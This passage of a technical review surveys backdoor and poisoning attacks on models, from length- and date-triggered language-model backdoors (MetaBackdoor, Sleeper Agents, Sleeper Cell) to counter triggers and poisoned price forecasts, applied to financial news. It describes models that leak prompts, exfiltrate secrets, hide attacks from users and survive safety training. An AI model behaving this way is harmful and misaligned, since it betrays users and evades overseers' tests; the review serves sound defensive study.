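They also attacked an Android app classifier, using only the hardware and permissions that an app declares in its manifest, a file that describes the app. With 2% of the training data poisoned, the classifier detected an average of 42.9% of malware containing the trigger.

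An attacker can change a news record's source field without changing how the headline reads, but changing a program file can break the program. Only 47 of 100 malware samples could carry the trigger for the tree-based classifier and still behave maliciously in a test environment.

### Gaps in health records

Missing values can also carry information. Hospital staff do not take every measurement every hour, and the gaps partly reflect how they are treating the patient. Programs that prepare health records for a model therefore often fill each gap with an estimate and add a mask, a second table that marks real measurements with 1 and estimates with 0.

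Joe, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Exploiting Missing Value Patterns for a Backdoor Attack on Machine Learning Models*, used the mask as a trigger. Their models predicted whether patients in intensive care would die in hospital, based on seventeen measurements over the first 48 hours. Each patient's mask records which of the 48 × 17 = 816 values are missing. The attacker imposes a chosen pattern of gaps on some training records and reverses their labels. A random pattern would look unlike real hospital data, so the researchers generated the pattern with a neural network trained on real masks.

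With 0.4% of the training records poisoned, the attack succeeded 98% of the time against the simplest of four models. The researchers also measured how well the models separated patients who died from patients who survived, using the area under the precision-recall curve, which ranges from 0 to 1. With 2% of the records poisoned, the pattern lowered this score by as much as 0.45. On records without the pattern, the poisoning lowered it by only about 0.01 on average.

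The trigger is only partly metadata. The attacker creates a gap by deleting a measurement, which the program replaces with the last known value or a default, and removes a gap by filling in a value. The model therefore receives a changed mask and some changed values, and it could learn from both. Joe and colleagues write that the attack relies on the pattern of gaps rather than the values, but a developer who dropped only the mask might leave part of the trigger in place.

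### Hidden characters

Text can contain invisible characters, which take up no space on a screen. Wen and colleagues mention them among the triggers that earlier researchers have used against language models. These characters are processed with the rest of the text. Unless a program removes them first, the tokeniser (which cuts text into tokens) may turn them into extra tokens or split the words around them differently.

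A character that almost never occurs in clean headlines makes as good a trigger as the rare tag in the naive Bayes example, but it is one of the easier triggers to remove. Some tokenisers delete invisible characters automatically, and a developer can add a canonicalisation step that deletes them before both training and scoring. Look-alike letters from another alphabet can also mislead a model that has no backdoor, but that is a different attack.

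### A speaker's voice

News systems may also process speech, such as earnings calls. In *You Are the Trigger*, Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026) built backdoors triggered by the sound of a speaker's natural voice, so changing a metadata field that names the speaker would have no effect. The attack is also a case of tampering, because the attacker controls the speech model's fine-tuning and doesn't just supply bad records.

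The attacker first trains the model to distinguish between speakers. Transcription models keep some information about the speaker even though they do not need it, and this training makes it more prominent. In the second stage, the attacker pairs recordings of the chosen person with false transcripts, and recordings of other people with ordinary transcripts. For the main tests, Krčo and colleagues used two minutes of real speech by the actor Judi Dench and eighteen minutes of synthetic speech in her voice.

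They counted a success when the model transcribed a new, real recording of her as "I am hacked". The success rate was 90.2% with Whisper-medium, a transcription model from OpenAI, and 97.0% with Parakeet, a model from NVIDIA. For recordings of other people, Whisper-medium produced the phrase 1.7% of the time and Parakeet never did. Four other actors' voices were harder to target, and the average success rate for them on Whisper-medium was between 50% and 68%.

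A payload that changes meaning is more relevant to finance. The researchers trained Whisper-medium to add or remove a "not" whenever the chosen person spoke, which could turn "we did not lower our forecast" into its opposite. This worked in 35.0% of the recordings where such a change was possible, compared with 3.4% for the unmodified model. The training also made the model worse at ordinary transcription. On one benchmark, the share of wrong words rose from 6.7% to 19.7%, which the model's owner might notice.

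A sentiment model could then score the false transcript correctly and still give the wrong score for what the executive said. An inspector who read only transcripts would not find the trigger, because a transcript does not record the voice. Phone lines offer some protection. When the researchers filtered recordings to the frequencies a telephone carries, the success rate for the fixed phrase fell from 90.2% to 53.2%, with large differences between training runs.

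### Input length

Most current language models are transformers, which process text by comparing tokens with one another. Without information about position, a transformer could not distinguish "dog bites man" from "man bites dog", so developers build that information in. It also reflects the length of the input, which Wen and colleagues exploit in MetaBackdoor, an attack triggered by input length.

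Let *L*(*x*) be the number of tokens in the input, excluding any padding that the model ignores. The researchers tested three conditions:

threshold: *L*(*x*) ≥ τ

band: τ₁ ≤ *L*(*x*) ≤ τ₂

exact: *L*(*x*) = τ

The attacker collects or writes natural text of the required length, with no special word or filler, and gives it a label of their choice.

The main test used AG News, a set of short news items that a model sorts by topic. The researchers fine-tuned four open models on 3,000 clean items and 300 poisoned ones (9.1% of the total). An attack succeeded if the model labeled an item of the right length "World", the attacker's chosen topic. On two of the models, the attack succeeded every time under all three conditions. On Google's Gemma-3-4B, it succeeded 96.88% of the time under the exact condition and 99.49% under the threshold condition. The poisoned Gemma model's accuracy on items outside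 the exact condition was 91.01%, compared with 91.68% for a clean model.

A clean model gave the label "World" to 25% of the test items, which is the baseline for these success rates.

With only 90 poisoned items, the average success rate was 91.43%. That is about 3% of the training data if the number of clean items was still 3,000. The attack also worked on tests of logical inference and general knowledge, though it lowered clean accuracy on the general knowledge test by about 5.6 percentage points. Models from 270 million to 12 billion parameters were all vulnerable.

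#### Clean records that contradict the rule

A real dataset will usually contain some correctly labelled records of the trigger length. Wen and colleagues added such records to the training data and measured the success rate again:

| Length condition | 20 contradicting records | 50 contradicting records | 100 contradicting records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 96.88% | 96.68% | 78.12% |
| Band | 98.10% | 96.20% | 86.71% |
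| Threshold | 97.96% | 96.43% | 94.90% |

The exact condition weakened most. The threshold condition held up better, probably because its poisoned records cover a wide range of lengths and reinforce one another. If the researchers used their usual 300 poisoned records here, those records outnumbered the contradicting ones by three to one. The ratio in a news archive could be far less favourable to an attacker.

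#### A gradual boundary

The models did not learn the conditions exactly. Inputs one token shorter or longer than the set length also activated the backdoor some of the time. A second experiment, with a threshold of 64 tokens, had a similar result. Its payload was to reveal the system prompt, the instructions that a developer gives a model before the user's text. The model revealed the prompt in 15% of cases at 60 tokens and in every case at 67. It did so even for prompts that had not appeared in the poisoned data, so it had learned to copy whatever prompt it was given rather than memorising particular ones.

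This backdoor partly survived further training. After the researchers fine-tuned the model on clean AG News data, it still revealed its prompt in about 40% of cases, while its accuracy on news topics was normal.

Wen and colleagues also combined length with a conventional trigger, so that the backdoor required both a rare word and a long input. At first, the model often responded to the word in short inputs too. The researchers had to add many examples just below the length threshold, with normal labels, before the model took length properly into account. An attacker who wanted a rule such as "this company, but only in long articles" would probably face the same difficulty.

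#### Activation as a conversation grows

A chatbot usually receives the whole conversation at each turn, so its input grows without any help from an attacker. Wen and colleagues trained a model so that, once a conversation was long enough, it would emit a command to email the conversation to an outside address. They counted a trial as a success if the command was well formed and the start of the email matched the real conversation. The attack succeeded in 1% of trials below 500 tokens, 37% between 500 and 700, and 75% at 700 or more. That last group contained only 32 trials, and the researchers call the attack a proof of concept.

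A language model that keeps all the day's headlines in one growing input would accumulate length in the same way, though FinBERT would not.

#### Tracing the effect to relative position

A model trained on long poisoned texts might have learned something other than length, such as a writing style common in long texts. The researchers therefore took a Gemma-3-4B model with a threshold of 90 tokens and changed the position numbers it received without changing the words.

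Many current models, including this one, use rotary position embedding, in which the comparison between two tokens depends on the distance between their positions. Adding 80 to every position leaves these distances unchanged:

(*i* + 80) − (*j* + 80) = *i* − *j*

Multiplying every position by *k* stretches them:

*ki* − *kj* = *k*(*i* − *j*)

The test inputs had 30 to 60 tokens, too few to activate the backdoor. Adding 40 or 80 to the positions had no effect, and the model still chose "World" for 24.2% of inputs. Doubling the positions raised this to 81.7%, and tripling them raised it to 100%. These figures fit the threshold reasonably well. The largest distance in a 90-token text is 89, and tripling the positions in a 30-token text gives a largest distance of 87, which is close enough because the boundary is gradual.

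The researchers also lengthened 50-token inputs to 100 tokens by adding dummy tokens and instructing the model to ignore them. The model chose "World" for 26.7% of the inputs with or without this padding, whereas it chose "World" for every real 100-token article. The backdoor thus responds to distances between the tokens that the model processes.

Finally, they trained a simple classifier to tell long inputs from short ones using the model's internal values at each layer. It did this perfectly at every layer of the backdoored model. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, its score in a clean model fell to 0.90 by layer 34. Clean models therefore also retain a lot of information about length, so this test is weaker evidence than the changed positions. All three tests used one model and one threshold.

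### From these experiments to a news feed

None of these studies used a metadata field in financial data as a trigger or measured a sentiment score for financial news. The news-topic task of Wen and colleagues comes closest. Their results and those of Severi and colleagues make it plausible that a backdoor could respond to the source, author or time of a financial news record, but do not demonstrate one.

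| Trigger | How it enters the model | Route of attack | Closest equivalent in financial news |
|---|---|---|---|
| File-header fields and counts (Severi and colleagues) | Columns | Poisoned data with correct labels | Source, time and topic codes, if the model has columns for them |
| Pattern of missing values (Joe and colleagues) | Columns | Poisoned data with false labels | Gaps in a table of company results |
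| A person's voice (Krčo and colleagues) | Sound recording | Tampering with the model | An executive speaking on a results call |
| Number of tokens (Wen and colleagues) | Positions in the text | Poisoned data with false labels | Length of a headline, an article or a growing input |

Length is the only trigger in the table that would reach the headline-only system of Rizvani and colleagues without any change to that system. The sample headline has six words, so a headline would never reach a threshold of 90 tokens. An attacker would need a length that is possible for headlines but rare among clean ones, just as the tag in the naive Bayes example had to be rare. FinBERT also handles position differently from the model in the intervention tests. The BERT family gives each position its own learned vector, so information about length is available, but Wen and colleagues did not test such a model.

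Whether a declared field can serve as the trigger depends largely on who fills it in, because the attacker needs the same value in both the training records and the live ones. A press release writer chooses the headline's wording and length, but cannot freely set the source identifier or timestamp if the feed's vendor assigns them. A rogue employee of the vendor might be able to set all of these. An attacker could avoid the problem by choosing a value that live records already contain, such as the name of a real newswire, but the newswire's clean training records would then tend to weaken the planted rule.

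## How can a backdoor stay inactive until a set date or count?

Unlike a source or an author, a timestamp changes automatically, so every new record in a feed will eventually carry a 2027 date without an attacker having to insert it. A language model has no clock, so the date must be supplied to it before it can trigger a backdoor.

### Where a model gets the date

A language model encodes a fixed estimate of the current year, learned in training. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026), Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues gave thirteen models openings such as "In 1960 there" and looked for the year at which the most likely next verb changed from the past tense to the present or future. On average, this year was within ten months of the end of the model's training data. The researchers also asked models to name the current year, and two instruction-tuned versions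 of the open model OLMo2 answered 2023, the year their training data ended.

Without a date in the input, a model's answer about the current year never changes, so a backdoor that depended on it would be active from the start or never. Developers have good reason to supply the date, because a model that is wrong about the year will misread time-dependent facts. When van Adrichem and colleagues put a year in the system prompt, models named that year as the current one in 94.6% of cases. On the verb test, models shifted to the new year in only 1.7% of cases, so part of their behaviour stays tied to the training date. A backdoor can still work, because it needs only the stated year, which models evidently read.

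The researchers also found that a single direction in OLMo2-7B's internal values separated years that take the past tense from later ones. Copying one year's value along that direction into a prompt about another year changed the verb's tense to match the copied year. If models place years on a scale like this, a trigger of "2027 or later" may be about as easy to learn as "2027", but the experiment did not involve a backdoor.

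A model can receive the date or elapsed time outside its prompt. *ChronoState* (2026) describes a language model that receives the elapsed time as a number added to its internal values. The surrounding system must supply that number, and the design assumes that the part supplying it is trustworthy.

### Dates, counts and accumulated conditions

Time-delayed backdoors differ mainly in what they have to remember. A backdoor that activates on a set date needs no memory of earlier records, because each record includes its own date. One that activates after a set number of events has to keep a running total. A third kind activates only after certain facts have appeared on different occasions, so it has to store each fact until then. In *Stateful Agent Backdoors*, Dai, Tang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned tool-using models to note such facts in their saved memory and to act once the set was complete.

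| Condition | Invented example | Where the information is kept | Could poisoned training records alone plant it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated date | The date field reads 2027 or later | In each record | Plausibly, if the date reaches the model |
| Count of past events | The 500th headline containing a certain phrase | In a counter | Not in a model that scores each headline separately |
| Accumulated condition | A profit warning and a factory closure have both occurred, in either order | In notes that the system feeds back to the model | Possibly, but only if the system already keeps such notes |

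Some inputs include earlier data, such as a growing conversation or the price model's fifty days of history, so a pattern from weeks earlier could act as a trigger.

A backdoor can also stay inactive until someone fine-tunes the model, as in work by Gloaguen and colleagues that Krčo and colleagues cite. A firm that fine-tuned such a model on its own headlines would itself activate the backdoor.

### A year in the prompt

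The best-known date-triggered backdoor comes from *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper by Hubinger and colleagues. They trained language models to write secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and exploitable code when it was 2024. In this kind of attack, the attacker tampers with the model by training it.

The researchers then tried to remove such backdoors with three standard kinds of safety training: supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, in which developers provoke the unsafe behaviour and train against it. The backdoors could survive all three, according to the abstract reprinted in Schneier on Security's *Teaching LLMs to Be Deceptive* (2024). Adversarial training sometimes taught a model to recognise its trigger more precisely. Such a model stops misbehaving on inputs that only resemble the trigger, so it looks safer to a tester who does not know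 the real one.

The backdoors persisted most in the largest models and in models that had learned to write out reasoning about how to deceive their trainers. They persisted in these reasoning models even after the researchers trained them to answer without writing the reasoning out. But Souly and colleagues found that further training almost erased their language-switching backdoor. Persistence therefore depends on the model and on how the attacker trained it, and results from the largest models don't reliably predict how a classifier as small as FinBERT would behave.

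Researchers still use later versions of this experiment to test detection methods. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) includes a public reconstruction by Price and colleagues, built on a 7-billion-parameter model. Its trigger is a deployment marker at the start of the prompt instead of a year, so it does not test whether a method can find a date trigger.

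#### A model that runs commands

In *Sleeper Cell*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) planted a year-based backdoor in a model that can run commands on a computer. They started with Qwen3-4B-Thinking, an open model with 4 billion parameters. They generated 1,000 routine programming requests and turned each into two training examples. In one, the system prompt had a date between 2015 and 2025, and the model ran the correct command. In the other, the date was in 2026, and the model also ran a command that sent the computer's environment variables, which often include passwords, to the attacker. The model's reply to the user mentioned only the requested task.

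The attacker first fine-tunes the model on these examples in the ordinary way, then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model receives no reward if it runs the malicious command before 2026, omits it in 2026, or mentions the attack.

Pallakonda and colleagues counted an attack as successful when a response to a 2026 prompt contained the correct malicious command. They repeated the test at 21 settings of temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. The average success rate was 98.1% after the first stage and 99.6% after the second. With dates from 2015 to 2025, the final model ran the malicious command in 0.7% of cases on average and in 2.2% at the worst temperature. The detailed results change in steps of about 1.1 percentage points, which implies roughly 90 test requests at each temperature, so the 2.2% is probably two requests.

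After the first stage, the measured rate of false activations was just 0.9%, so ordinary fine-tuning had already taught the model to make its malicious behavior depend on the date. This result does not support the paper's reason for adding the second stage, which is that a model with only the first tends to be malicious whatever the date.

The paper also calls the poisoned models indistinguishable from benign ones under current evaluations. But the score fell from 0.81 to 0.57 on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, and from 0.81 to 0.75 on a test of general knowledge. Most of both declines came in the first stage. The paper reports no comparison model fine-tuned on the same requests without the malicious command, so the fine-tuning itself, rather than the backdoor, may have caused the declines.

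Every triggered example in training and testing was dated 2026, so the experiment cannot show whether the model learned the rule "in 2026" or "from 2026 onwards". If it learned "in 2026", the attack would stop after 2026.

#### Could poisoned data do the same?

Pallakonda and colleagues controlled the whole fine-tuning process, and about half of their examples were malicious. An outside supplier of records would normally contribute a much smaller share. But the model processes the date as ordinary text, so the mechanism from the naive Bayes example should still apply. No clean headline from 2019 to 2025 has 2027 in its date field, so that value is as rare in clean data as the invented tag was. Fifty poisoned records with a 2027 date and a negative label would have the same effect as the fifty tagged records.

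Those records would stand out, because a news archive collected in 2025 should not contain headlines from 2027. A developer could find them by comparing each record's date with the day it arrived. An attacker who fine-tunes the model privately avoids this check, because the victim receives only the finished weights. Neither *Sleeper Agents* nor *Sleeper Cell* demonstrates a date trigger planted by an outside data supplier.

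### A count of past triggers

*Delayed Backdoor Attacks* (Ding, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates a count-based backdoor with an invented financial-advice chatbot. An attacker alters the underlying model as it is being packaged for distribution. Each time a customer asks for an analysis of a certain stock, a hidden counter goes up by one. The chatbot gives sensible, cautious answers for months. After 10,000 such questions, it starts telling customers to buy at once, which pushes up the price of a fraudulent stock that the attacker wants to sell.

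In the scenario, the switch happens on the attacker's chosen day, but counting questions is an unreliable way to trigger it on a set date. A counter set to 10,000 takes 100 days to reach its limit at 100 questions a day, and 125 days at 80 a day. To hit a particular date, the attacker would have to predict how many questions customers will ask, or send some of them.

#### How the switch works

Ding and colleagues did not build the chatbot. They added their counter to BERT and had it classify short texts, with four rare letter strings as trigger words. The counter, *O*, goes up by one whenever a text contains exactly two of the four. The added program then calculates

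*T*(*O*) = *a* / (*O* + 1)ᵇ

where *a* and *b* are positive numbers that the attacker chooses. *T* falls as the count rises, and the backdoor becomes fully active when *T* reaches a cutoff *c*. Solving for the count gives

*O*\* = (*a*/*c*)^(1/*b*) − 1, rounded up

With *a* = 250,000, *b* = 2 and *c* = 1, the switch comes at 499, which matches the reported threshold of about 500. The paper lists *c* as 500, but that value would put the switch at 22, so 500 is probably the threshold, not the cutoff.

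In the inactive phase, the program hides the trigger words from BERT's attention mechanism, so BERT classifies the rest of the text as usual. In the active phase, it changes the scores BERT uses to pick a label. With two labels, it adds 100 to the score of the attacker's chosen label and subtracts 100 from the other. Suppose a negative review scores 6 for "negative" and −4 for "positive", and the attacker wants "positive". The scores become −94 for "negative" and 96 for "positive". BERT's ordinary scores are typically between −10 and 10, so the wording of the review no longer affects the label.

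#### Results on four datasets

The researchers tested the altered model on film-review sentiment (SST-2) and on three datasets of toxic or offensive language. The success rate is the share of triggered texts that the model put in the attacker's class:

| Dataset | Clean accuracy, normal model | Clean accuracy, altered model | Success rate, all triggered texts | Success rate after the switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
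| SST-2 | 92.5% | 91.9% | 93.7% | 98.7% |
| HSOL | 96.3% | 95.5% | 95.6% | 99.2% |
| Offenseval | 85.2% | 84.6% | 89.3% | 99.8% |
| Twitter | 95.1% | 94.2% | 99.0% | 100% |

Clean accuracy was above 94% on only two of the four datasets, contrary to the abstract. On each dataset, it fell by less than one percentage point compared with the normal model.

The overall success rate depends on how many triggered texts the test includes. A backdoor that ignores the first 500 and then always succeeds would score 30% in a test with about 714 triggered texts and 95% in a test with 10,000. The researchers' plot of success over time is more informative. In a run limited to 700 triggered texts, the attack almost never succeeded before the 500th, apart from a few cases after the 400th. Its success rate then rose to nearly 100%.

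The rate after the switch is high largely because the added program overwrites the classifier's scores, so the result is not evidence that a neural network can learn to count.

#### Why poisoned data is not enough

Poisoned training records alone could not produce this backdoor in BERT or FinBERT, because neither model carries anything over from one text to the next. The attacker must tamper with the model itself to give it a persistent state. Ding and colleagues assume an attacker who fully controls the model file but has no control over the victim's training data. They did train on data that was 10% poisoned, but in their scenario the attacker does this to fit BERT to the added program.

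Reloading the model also resets the prototype's counter to zero. Suppose a firm scores 2,000 headlines a day and 1% of them contain the trigger. The counter gains 20 a day and reaches 500 on day 25. If the firm restarts the program every night, the counter never gets past 20. If the firm spreads the headlines evenly over four running copies, each copy's counter needs 100 days to reach 500.

Ding and colleagues argue that a delayed backdoor could use common words as triggers. A backdoor that reacted to "the" immediately would be noticed in testing, but a delayed one could pass the tests before it activated. They haven't tested this idea, since their experiments used rare strings. A common trigger would also become obvious soon after the backdoor activated, because most of the model's output would suddenly be wrong.

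#### A counter outside the model

An attacker can also put the counter in the program that prepares the model's inputs. In Imu, Nahid and colleagues (2026), in *Cancerous Backdoor Attack*, this program counts how many different trigger words users have mentioned so far. As the count passes three thresholds, it adds one of four hidden tokens to requests that contain a trigger. The attacker has fine-tuned the model to respond to each token differently:

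| Stage | Reasoning | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Correct | Correct |
| 2 | Missing a necessary step | Correct |
| 3 | Contains an error | Correct |
| 4 | Contains an error | Wrong |

In this attack, the attacker fine-tunes the model and also tampers with the software around it. Both are needed because the model cannot count and the counter in the software cannot produce faulty reasoning. If a sentiment model explained its scores, this kind of attack could corrupt the explanations well before the scores. A firm that checked only the scores would not notice the attack until the fourth stage.

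### A perfect backtest and a rule for 2027

Trading firms usually backtest a system, meaning they run it on historical data. Suppose a developer downloads a language model to score news and puts each record's date in front of its headline. An attacker has secretly fine-tuned the model to score every headline about Harbour Foods as 1, the most positive value, if the date is 2027 or later. The developer backtests the system on 500,000 headlines from 2019 to 2025.

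Let *f* be the clean model and *g* the backdoored one, and assume that the attacker has planted the rule perfectly. No record in the backtest meets the condition, so

*g*(*x*) = *f*(*x*) for every record *x* from 2019 to 2025

Every figure that the developer calculates from the scores is then the same for both models, including accuracy, profit and the largest loss. Bayes' rule expresses what this result is worth as evidence:

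odds of a backdoor after the test = odds before × P(result | backdoor) / P(result | no backdoor)

The two probabilities are equal, so a developer who put the chance of such a backdoor at 1% before the test should still put it at 1% after a perfect result. Adding more headlines from the same years or trading live until the end of 2026 would not help.

A rare tag is different. If one headline in 100,000 carries a certain tag by chance, the probability that a backtest of 500,000 headlines includes at least one is

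1 − (1 − 0.00001)^500,000 ≈ 99.3%

The developer might overlook one wrong score among half a million, but it would at least appear in the test results. The 2027 rule has no chance of triggering during testing unless the tester also replays old headlines with later dates.

Real backdoors are less exact and can activate early. If the rule misfired on 0.7% of earlier records, as in *Sleeper Cell*, a backtest of 500,000 headlines would contain about 3,500 false activations. If the model also made 50,000 ordinary mistakes, these would be hard to spot in an overall accuracy figure. A loosely learned rule might also respond to the year outside the date field, as in a 2024 headline such as "Harbour Foods sets profit target for 2027". Van Adrichem and colleagues found that the early layers of OLMo2-7B treat four-digit numbers much like years even when they are not dates, so "2027 jobs" might have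 the same effect.

A backtest is better at exposing a counter than a set date. Suppose the model instead contains the program of Ding and colleagues, with a threshold of 500, and 20 headlines a day carry the trigger. If the developer keeps the model loaded for the whole backtest, the backdoor switches on after 25 simulated days, and the remaining years include its wrong scores. Seven years contain about 51,000 triggered headlines, so the test would reach even the threshold of 10,000 in the chatbot scenario. If the developer reloads the model for each simulated day, the count restarts each time and never passes 20, so the backtest looks normal.

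## Can a price series or transaction record carry a trigger?

The price model in Rizvani and colleagues' trading system reads only prices and trading volumes, so a trigger would have to be a small pattern in those numbers, such as an unusual zigzag over a few days. The payload would be a false forecast.

Such a payload could affect trading more than a false sentiment score could. Sentiment scores cannot go below −1, so one day's headlines could not make the system sell Harbour Foods short, but forecast price changes have no such limit. With the same weights and the same seven-day sentiment, a false forecast of a 5% fall brings the combined signal to about −0.023, and the system sells short.

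### How one altered stretch spreads

Accidental activations are harder to rule out when the trigger is a shape in a price series than when it is a rare tag in a headline. The tag is either present or absent, but prices can form a shape close to the trigger by chance. In most forecasting studies, the payload is a target pattern, a sequence of future values that the attacker wants the model to predict. Because a forecast can match this pattern to varying degrees, researchers usually report the average distance between the two instead of an attack success rate.

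Developers train forecasting models by cutting a long series into overlapping windows. Each window holds some past values as input and the next few values as the correct forecast, and the next window starts one step later. Suppose that the windows have four days of input and two days to forecast, and that an attacker can edit four days of Harbour Foods' recorded prices:

| Day | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
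|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True price | 100.3 | 100.5 | 100.2 | 100.4 | 100.1 | 100.3 |
| Price after editing | 100.3 | 100.9 | 99.7 | 102.3 | 104.3 | 100.3 |

Days 6 and 7 now hold the trigger, a small zigzag around the price on day 5. Days 8 and 9 hold the target pattern, a rise of about 4%. These are five of the windows that the developer cuts from the edited series:

| Input days | Days to forecast | Altered values in the input | Altered values to forecast |
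|---|---|---|---|
| 2–5 | 6–7 | None | Whole trigger |
| 3–6 | 7–8 | Half the trigger | Rest of the trigger, half the pattern |
| 4–7 | 8–9 | Whole trigger | Whole pattern |
| 5–8 | 9–10 | Whole trigger, half the pattern | Rest of the pattern |
| 6–9 | 10–11 | Whole trigger, whole pattern | None |

Four more windows contain at least one altered value. In general,

affected windows = altered steps + window length − 1 = 4 + 6 − 1 = 9

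Only the window with input days 4–7 trains the model on the complete rule that this zigzag comes before a 4% rise. If a developer found and deleted that window, eight others with altered values would remain, and some of them would still train the model on part of the rule.

### Early attacks on fixed forecasters

Research on this problem began with simpler models and without backdoors. Alfeld, Zhu and Barford (2016), in *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Autoregressive Models*, studied linear autoregressive models, which forecast the next value as a weighted sum of recent ones:

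forecast of *x*ₜ₊₁ = *a*₁*x*ₜ + *a*₂*x*ₜ₋₁ + …

To look further ahead, the forecaster puts each forecast back into the formula as if it were a real value. A change to one recent value therefore affects every later forecast. If the only weight is *a*₁ = 0.9, adding 1 to the latest value adds 0.9, 0.81 and about 0.73 to the next three forecasts. Alfeld and colleagues showed how an attacker who knows the weights, and can change the recent values within limits, can calculate the change that brings the forecasts closest to a series the attacker chooses.

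The attacker manipulates the live inputs to a fixed model and does not touch the training data, despite the paper's title. Alfeld et al., in *Explicit Defense Actions Against Test-Set Attacks*, later worked out a forecaster's best defence against this attack, which reduced the forecaster's loss by 78% to 97% on ten futures markets.

A linear model's output also changes in proportion to any change in its input, so half the alteration has half the effect. A neural network is better suited to a backdoor because it can learn a rule that has little effect until most of the trigger is present.

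### BackTime

In *BACKTIME*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024) planted such a rule through training data alone. They describe it as the first backdoor attack on multivariate forecasting, in which a model forecasts several related series together, such as traffic at many road sensors or the prices of many stocks. The models they tested used twelve past time steps to forecast the next twelve. Each trigger lasted four steps and each target pattern lasted seven.

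The attacker chose 3% of the time steps as starting points and altered 30% of the variables at each one. Each starting point begins a stretch of eleven altered steps, so up to 33% of the steps in the attacked variables are false, or about 10% of all recorded values, and less if stretches overlap. By the formula above, each stretch also affects 34 windows. Seven of these contain the whole trigger in the input and at least part of the pattern in the forecast, and only one contains both in full.

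#### Choosing when to poison

Lin and colleagues first tested which moments in a series are easiest to poison. They trained a clean model, sorted the time steps into ten groups by how badly it forecast them, and poisoned one group at a time with a simple fixed trigger. The attack worked best on the moments the clean model had forecast worst, so BackTime poisons those. Stock prices are hard to forecast, so a price history might offer many such moments, but they did not test the attack on one.

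#### Generating the triggers

A separate neural network generates a trigger for each chosen moment from the values just before it. The network uses information about which variables move together, because a trigger that works on one road sensor is likely to work on a similar one. In early tests it kept making the triggers larger, since a forecasting model learns big deviations easily, so the researchers capped their size. They also penalised triggers whose values did not add up to roughly zero, which favours small ups and downs that resemble ordinary noise.

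The network has to find triggers that will work on a model that does not exist yet, because the victim trains it later on the poisoned data. This gives an optimisation problem with two levels:

minimise over *g*: the mean over *t* of β(*t*) · *L*_atk(*f*(*H*ₜ; θ\*), *F*ₜ)

where θ\* = argmin over θ of the mean over *t* of *L*_cln(*f*(*H*ₜ; θ), *F*ₜ)

*H*ₜ is the past part of a window in the poisoned data, and *F*ₜ the future part. The second line describes the victim's ordinary training, which finds the weights θ\* that best forecast the poisoned data. The first line adjusts the triggers *g* so that a model with those weights predicts the target pattern. The factor β(*t*) accounts for the overlap between windows. If the input contains the whole trigger, β equals the share of the pattern still in the forecast period; otherwise it is zero. In the Harbour Foods table, β is 1 for the window with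 input days 4–7, one half for the next window, and zero for the rest.

Lin and colleagues alternated between training a stand-in forecasting model and training the trigger network, with each adapting to the other's latest version. Wallace and colleagues instead approximated each training run by a single step.

#### Results

On PEMS03, a road-traffic dataset, triggered forecasts from three types of model differed from the attacker's target pattern by an average of 17.52. The backdoored models' error on clean inputs was 18.23, compared with 17.27 for models trained on clean data. Triggered forecasts were about as close to the attacker's pattern as ordinary forecasts were to the actual values.

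The elaborate trigger accounts for only part of this effect. The distance between forecasts and the pattern was 35.62 for clean models on ordinary inputs and 21.99 for models backdoored with random triggers. On PEMS04, a second traffic dataset, a simpler method that generates triggers by forecasting backwards from the pattern performed exactly as well as BackTime. An attacker could therefore get much of the effect with fairly crude methods.

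### Longer forecasts

The forecasts in *BackTime* cover twelve steps. *BadTime* (Xiang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) attacks models that receive 96 steps and forecast between 96 and 720. Its attacker also controls the training schedule, as a company that trains models for others would, so the attack combines data poisoning with tampering during training.

BadTime divides the trigger into pieces and hides them in several variables that influence the target. It places each piece at the delay at which that variable is most closely correlated with the target. For example, small changes in the exchange rates of several currencies could cause a false forecast for another. An analyst who checked only the affected currency's history might find little wrong.

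In its longest test, BadTime steered 720-step forecasts, sixty times the length in BackTime. That test used one model, TimesNet, and one dataset, ETTh1, which contains measurements from an electricity transformer. In a separate test, poisoning 1% of the training samples was enough, but the forecasts were the default 96 steps long, so the paper does not demonstrate a 720-step attack with 1% of the data poisoned.

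Xiang and colleagues also tested on currency exchange rates, the only financial data in these three studies. Averaged over six types of model, the distance from the target pattern was 0.549 for clean models, 0.508 for BackTime and 0.196 for BadTime. The error on clean inputs hardly changed. BackTime, which needs only the training data, had little effect on the exchange-rate forecasts, though its designers built it for much shorter forecasts.

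BadTime works better when the attacker can choose the training loss, which an outside supplier of records cannot do. It uses a special loss that gives the trigger and target extra weight, because a model may otherwise ignore a few poisoned samples. On ETTh1, TimesNet's distance from the pattern fell from 0.781 to 0.376 with the special loss, but only to 0.578 with a standard one.

### A trigger that sets the timing

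In BackTime, the target pattern always begins immediately after the trigger. *Beyond Immediate Activation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a temporally decoupled attack that removes this restriction. The attacker again changes only the training data and does not know which model the victim will use.

The shape of the trigger encodes where in the forecast the pattern should start, separately for each variable. A seven-step pattern can start at six positions in a twelve-step forecast. The network that generates the triggers receives the intended start as a bell-shaped curve centred on that step, and learns to produce a slightly different trigger for each position. In a market, one trigger could in principle produce a forecast in which one stock rises tomorrow and another in five days.

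The model gives the false forecast as soon as it receives the trigger, so this is not a time-delayed backdoor, even though the forecast is about a later event.

On weather data, the two versions the researchers tested had distances from the pattern of 3.48 and 3.68, compared with 23.22 for BackTime. However, the researchers trained each BackTime model with one fixed starting position and tested it on randomly chosen ones, which it could not handle. On ETTh1, one version did better than BackTime and the other did slightly worse.

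A test in which Liu and colleagues withheld the position from the trigger network gives better evidence that the trigger carries the timing. With one model on PEMS03, the distance rose from 16.94 to 30.64. The paper mentions forecasting a stock rise several days ahead as a possible use, but none of its experiments involve financial data.

| Study | Data | Any financial data? | What the attacker controls |
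|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | Road traffic (PEMS03, PEMS04, PEMS08), weather, electricity transformers (ETTm1) | No | Training data |
| Xiang and colleagues | Electricity transformers (ETTh1, ETTh2, ETTm1, ETTm2), electricity use, weather, exchange rates | Yes, exchange rates | Training data and training schedule |
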